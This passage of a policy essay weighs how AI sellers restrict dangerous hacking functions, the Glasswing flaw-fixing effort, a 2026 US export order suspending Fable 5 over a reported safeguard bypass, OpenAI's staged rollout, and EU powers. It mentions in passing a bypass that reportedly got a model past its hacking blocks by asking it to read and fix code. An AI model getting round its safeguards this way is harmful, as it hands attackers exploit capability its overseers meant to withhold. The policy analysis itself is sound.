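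An attacker can switch to an open model too. A block therefore prevents only the extra harm that an attacker could do with the seller's model compared with the best uncontrolled one. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from attackers. Let *H*₁ be the harm an attacker would do with the seller's model and *H*₀ the harm with the open one, and let *B*₁ and *B*₀ be the corresponding benefits to a legitimate user. If everyone who is blocked switches to the open model, blocking makes sense when

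$$p(H_1-H_0) > (1-p)(B_1-B_0)$$

Suppose one in 1,000 requests for an exploit comes from an attacker, who would do harm of 200,000 with the seller's model and 20,000 with an open model. The rest come from defenders, who would each gain 100 from the seller's model and 20 from the open one. For every 1,000 requests, blocking prevents harm of 180,000 and deprives defenders of gains of about 80,000, so the seller should block. If the open model later improves until the attacker could do harm of 190,000 with it and each defender would gain 60, blocking prevents harm of only 10,000 and deprives defenders of about 40,000. Blocking then does more harm than good, even though the seller's model hasn't changed.

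A seller should review its blocks function by function whenever a strong open model appears. In July, the block on reading attack logs was a good candidate for relaxing, because GLM-5.2 could already read them and the work mainly helps victims. The August results gave sellers a reason to keep blocking the general public from using their models to write exploits. Vetting also helps by exempting approved defenders from the block, but few defenders can wait for approval during a break-in.

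CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the US models it used for comparison. Strict blocks may still make sense in biology, even when open models have nearly caught up, because a single attack could do so much harm.

Sellers could abuse this argument, because a company that wants more sales can nearly always find an open model that does something similar and claim that its own blocks have become pointless. Independent tests such as those by AISI and CAISI make that claim easier to check. The tests should compare whole tasks, since an open model that answers the same question as the company's model may still fail to complete the attack.

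### Is a few months' delay worth having?

The best argument for a temporary restriction is that defenders can use the time to repair flaws before attackers find them. Project Glasswing gave its partners this head start. Anthropic says that by 22 May, it and these partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

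Anthropic also scanned open-source software, for which it publishes more complete figures. The table's May figures come from The Decoder (2026), and its November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The November column includes flaws found by other Claude models, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
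| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

In the November figures, the outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, so most of the findings seem to be real. But maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many reports went out without outside review, at some maintainers' request, and may include false alarms.

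The number of known fixes rose by 532 between the two dates, or a little over three a day. At that rate, a delay of four to seven months would allow about 390 to 680 fixes. Clearing the flaws already reported in November would take almost four years, even with no new reports. Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day, so the backlog was growing.

These figures may understate the progress. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Maintainers also probably fix the worst flaws first. One fixed flaw, in the encryption software wolfSSL, could have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, so fixing that flaw may matter more than fixing hundreds of minor ones.

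But outsiders have found reasons for caution. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compares Anthropic's dashboard, which then listed 421 fixes, with its detailed ledger, which listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the published records. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

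The main shortage is of people to check reports and write fixes. By May, a severe flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can move faster when they fix their own code. Claude Security customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. A head start therefore helps large companies with security staff much more than it helps volunteers, and some fixes don't need the restricted model.

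A fix can also help attackers until everyone has installed it, because it shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that were known but not yet widely fixed. Once attackers have a similar model, organisations that take months to install updates will be in more danger, even if maintainers fixed the flaws during the delay.

A delay of a few months still seems worthwhile. Even a few hundred repairs to widely used software can protect many people, and an unrestricted release in April would have given attackers the same tool before most of those repairs existed. But sellers could get much more from the delay by helping maintainers keep up. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. Anthropic's $35 million in credits pays for computing, which can help write patches, but a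 volunteer with 50 unread reports may need paid help more than another scan.

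## What happens when a government decides who may buy?

A restriction gives defenders a head start only if the blocks work, and a government may not trust the seller's assurance that they do. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government barred all foreigners from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its new model at the government's request. Both companies were already choosing who could use their dangerous functions, and now officials were also influencing who could use the general product.

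### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models worldwide and kept its other models on sale.

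The government had learned of the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, and it disagreed with Anthropic about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He compared what the bypass unlocked to a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier model releases.

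Anthropic's later tests, in which weaker models found the same flaws, support its view of this technique. But officials had to decide without those results, and they may have reasoned that if one company could get past the blocks within days, others would find something worse.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when Commerce let a list of US organisations use it again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Commerce's letter, which also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Officials could review a list of about 100 organisations, but they had no such list for a product that anyone could sign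 up for. For those few days, knowing who its customers were helped Anthropic's sales more than having strong blocks on dangerous functions.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached to lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

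Anthropic also published its own commitments to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside them. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses, set aside computing power for government research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. A large company has the resources for this, but a smaller developer might struggle to lend staff and computing power to the government before it has sold anything.

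### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

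Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule fits a foreign employee who works with the weights, but is much harder to apply to a customer who sends a question and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such a customer never receives the model. BIS has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

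Commerce could reply that customers can extract the technology through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the original source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every answer from Fable a controlled release. The essay also points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, for an order that covered foreigners from every country.

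Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible. The rules cover information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps build a hacking tool might qualify. That would justify controlling such answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's blocks could not stop them, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little reason to settle the question.

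R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The Fable case suggests that a hosted model has one, since a single government letter took the model off the market worldwide in an evening. The government couldn't have done this to an open-weight model after people had downloaded it. The control that hosting gives a seller over its customers also exposes the seller to government orders, so a company that takes more care to keep its model under control is easier to shut down than one that gives the weights away.

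### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials were reacting to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and its preview began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which gave feedback.

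| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | A binding order three days after launch | A request before launch |
| Main concern | A reported bypass of the safeguards | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody for two weeks, then about 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 only | A small group of partners whose names the government had seen |
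| General availability | 1 July, after 18 full days offline | 9 July, after a 13-day preview |

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. It called the preview a short-term step and the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

Axios' *Scoop* then reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, after tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A White House official objected to that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

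The official was probably right in law, since OpenAI had received a request and could have refused it. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, and nobody outside the government knew when they would return. If OpenAI expected a two-week delay if it agreed and feared a two-month suspension if it refused, agreeing would save time on average as long as the chance of a suspension was above about 23%. It would also spare OpenAI from withdrawing a model that customers had started to rely on.

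Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later made the pressure explicit. He told a House committee in July that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### What the executive order of 2 June allows

The voluntary process comes from an executive order that President Trump signed a week before Fable's launch. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners,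 and may work with officials to choose those partners.

In a staged launch, the government would see the model first and help to select the vetted customers who get it next. Trump also uses the order to tell officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Companies rarely include such small organisations when they hand-pick customers, so government involvement could widen access as well as narrow it.

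The White House official cited the order as proof that companies need no permission. Under the relevant clause, nothing in that section should "be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence for releasing AI models, so agencies can't use the section as a legal basis for licensing. They can still use other laws, and a later clause leaves their existing powers untouched. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export law to impose a licence requirement on Fable.

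The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which didn't exist yet when OpenAI agreed to its preview. In early July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government and the companies were still negotiating release standards. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was ready, but the official who confirmed this wouldn't describe it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published it. The companies in the talks presumably know what is in it, but a start-up planning its first frontier model, or a bank deciding whether to rely on one, can't look up the rules.

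### What sellers and customers stand to lose

Anthropic had tried to block ordinary Fable customers from using the hacking functions. Because of doubts about whether the block worked, those customers could not use the model at all. A single weak block can therefore put all of a seller's revenue from the general version at risk.

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, or about $12.7 million a day, losing them for 18 days would cost roughly $230 million. If every customer did the same work on Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic would recover half of that. Few businesses depended on the models because they had been on sale for only three days, and the same order in November would have done much more damage.

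Customers who had adopted Fable 5 quickly were the worst off. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes an early test in which the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. A company halfway through such a project on 12 June had to wait or finish it with a weaker model. Subscribers whose plans included Fable until 22 June got only the first three days of access. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in their plans until 7 July, for up to half of their weekly limits, and later extended this to 12 July.

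The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka concludes that businesses shouldn't depend on a single model. But a second American supplier gives only partial protection, because the same government can act against both. From 26 to 30 June, the general public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. Older models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed available, so the cheapest precaution is probably software that can switch to an older model and still work acceptably. A foreign company that wants protection from US orders needs a supplier outside the US or an open-weight model on its own machines. If many companies make that choice, the US government will have less control than before over how people use powerful models.

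The order also made identity checks more valuable. Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities, it could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

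Checking everyone would be expensive, though. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. If 200 million people used it and each check cost $1, Anthropic would spend $200 million, nearly as much as the suspension cost in the example above. It would also hold a collection of identity documents that would attract thieves, and many users would leave rather than submit a passport. Business accounts are a better place to start, because employers already know their staff and can vouch for them.

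Nationality is also a poor guide to whether a customer is dangerous. Checking it would let in an American extortionist and keep out a Canadian nurse. A seller that checks its customers should therefore find out what they do and how well they protect their accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do in their verified access programmes. It should collect nationality mainly in case the government issues another order like this one.

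### The case for giving government a say

Intelligence agencies may know which flaws foreign hackers are already using and which targets they are after. A company can't test its model against secret information it doesn't have, so a classified test run by the NSA could reveal a danger that the company's own tests would miss.

The seller also has a financial interest in the answer. Reddie observes that AI companies now control access to strategically important technology, but their commercial incentives don't necessarily match the public interest. A company that bears only part of the harm will sometimes sell a function it should remove, and voters cannot replace its managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of this argument. Days before the order, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, based on third-party assessments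 and with protections against political favouritism.

There is also a case for suspending access before officials have fully checked the evidence. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a quick, sweeping suspension the conservative move if officials believe that a bypass gives foreigners dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could restore access after 18 days, but nobody can take back a working exploit once an attacker has it. The argument weakens as a suspension continues, because officials have more time to check the evidence and defenders lose more.

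### What went wrong in June

The government did little to make its decision accountable. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Kessler told Congress that no other departments had formally reviewed it, because the law didn't require that for this kind of letter. He said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and that CAISI does such assessments. But by Anthropic's account, CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the government reasoned that way.

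Elected representatives from both parties did get to question Kessler about the decision at the July hearing, but about a month late. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules for everyone. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan much the same about the GPT-5.6 preview, where customers the government rejected had no published criteria to consult and no way to appeal. Anthropic's verification programme is far from perfect, but it has offered applicants published criteria and a way to appeal.

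Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* describes an order that looks like payback. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, though a judge temporarily blocked the label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the export order by saying that every passing day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Brown also cites reports that Anthropic had told the government about Fable several times before the launch and heard no objection. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the earlier dispute.

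The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the retaliation theory, because it suggests that officials were worried about any model with this level of hacking ability. But officials spoke with OpenAI before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch that took effect immediately. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model, if Sacks's account is right, would explain the difference, but so would a grudge against the company.

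The order hurt foreign customers, whatever its motive. It treated a hospital in an allied country the same as a Russian spy, and it cut off Project Glasswing's foreign members. Commerce reopened Mythos 5 on 26 June, but only to US organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. European lawmakers called the US power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to build up its own AI.

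Anthropic and Rozenshtein want Congress to replace such letters with a law that sets standards and a clear process. Brown doubts that any such law could be neutral, since whoever can block a model will be tempted to use that power against opponents. Published criteria wouldn't remove the temptation, but they would at least let a court check whether a decision followed them. It would also help to give the government a deadline for producing its evidence, because even an order that a court later overturns can do most of its damage in the first few weeks.

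### Europe's power to keep a model out

The European Union has put a power of this kind into published law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's sale in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. Developers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, 3% is about $2 billion.

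The Act protects companies better than the June letter did, because they can read the grounds for action in advance and respond before the Commission decides. It also applies to a market, so a seller could comply by blocking sales in the EU without knowing anyone's nationality. But a slower process could leave a dangerous model on sale while the two sides exchange documents.

This power doesn't solve the problem the European lawmakers complained about. The Commission can keep an American model out of Europe, but it can't make an American company supply one when the US government forbids it. A European power company that wants Mythos can now get it only if Anthropic approves and two governments don't object.

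### New rules since October

The most prominent US agreement on frontier models is the White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with administration officials to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

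An auditor could help a seller in a dispute like the one in June, because the government would have evidence from someone other than the company. But the accord does not settle who may buy a model. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord's flexibility but complains that companies still don't know when, how or on what grounds the government can intervene.

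In November, BIS issued a binding rule on a related problem, Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide computing power equivalent to more than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies based in China or other listed countries. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

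Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also reaches data centre customers that train or provide models for companies from the listed countries. It could therefore affect some sales of hosted models, such as when a cloud provider in Malaysia runs a model for a large Chinese business. But the rule limits how much computing the business can use, whether it wants to write exploits or translate contracts, so it does little to separate dangerous functions from harmless ones.

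BIS did at least publish the rule and invite comments for 60 days, unlike with the Fable letter. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. Without that listing, Commerce will probably have to send another letter if it wants to stop the sale of another model.
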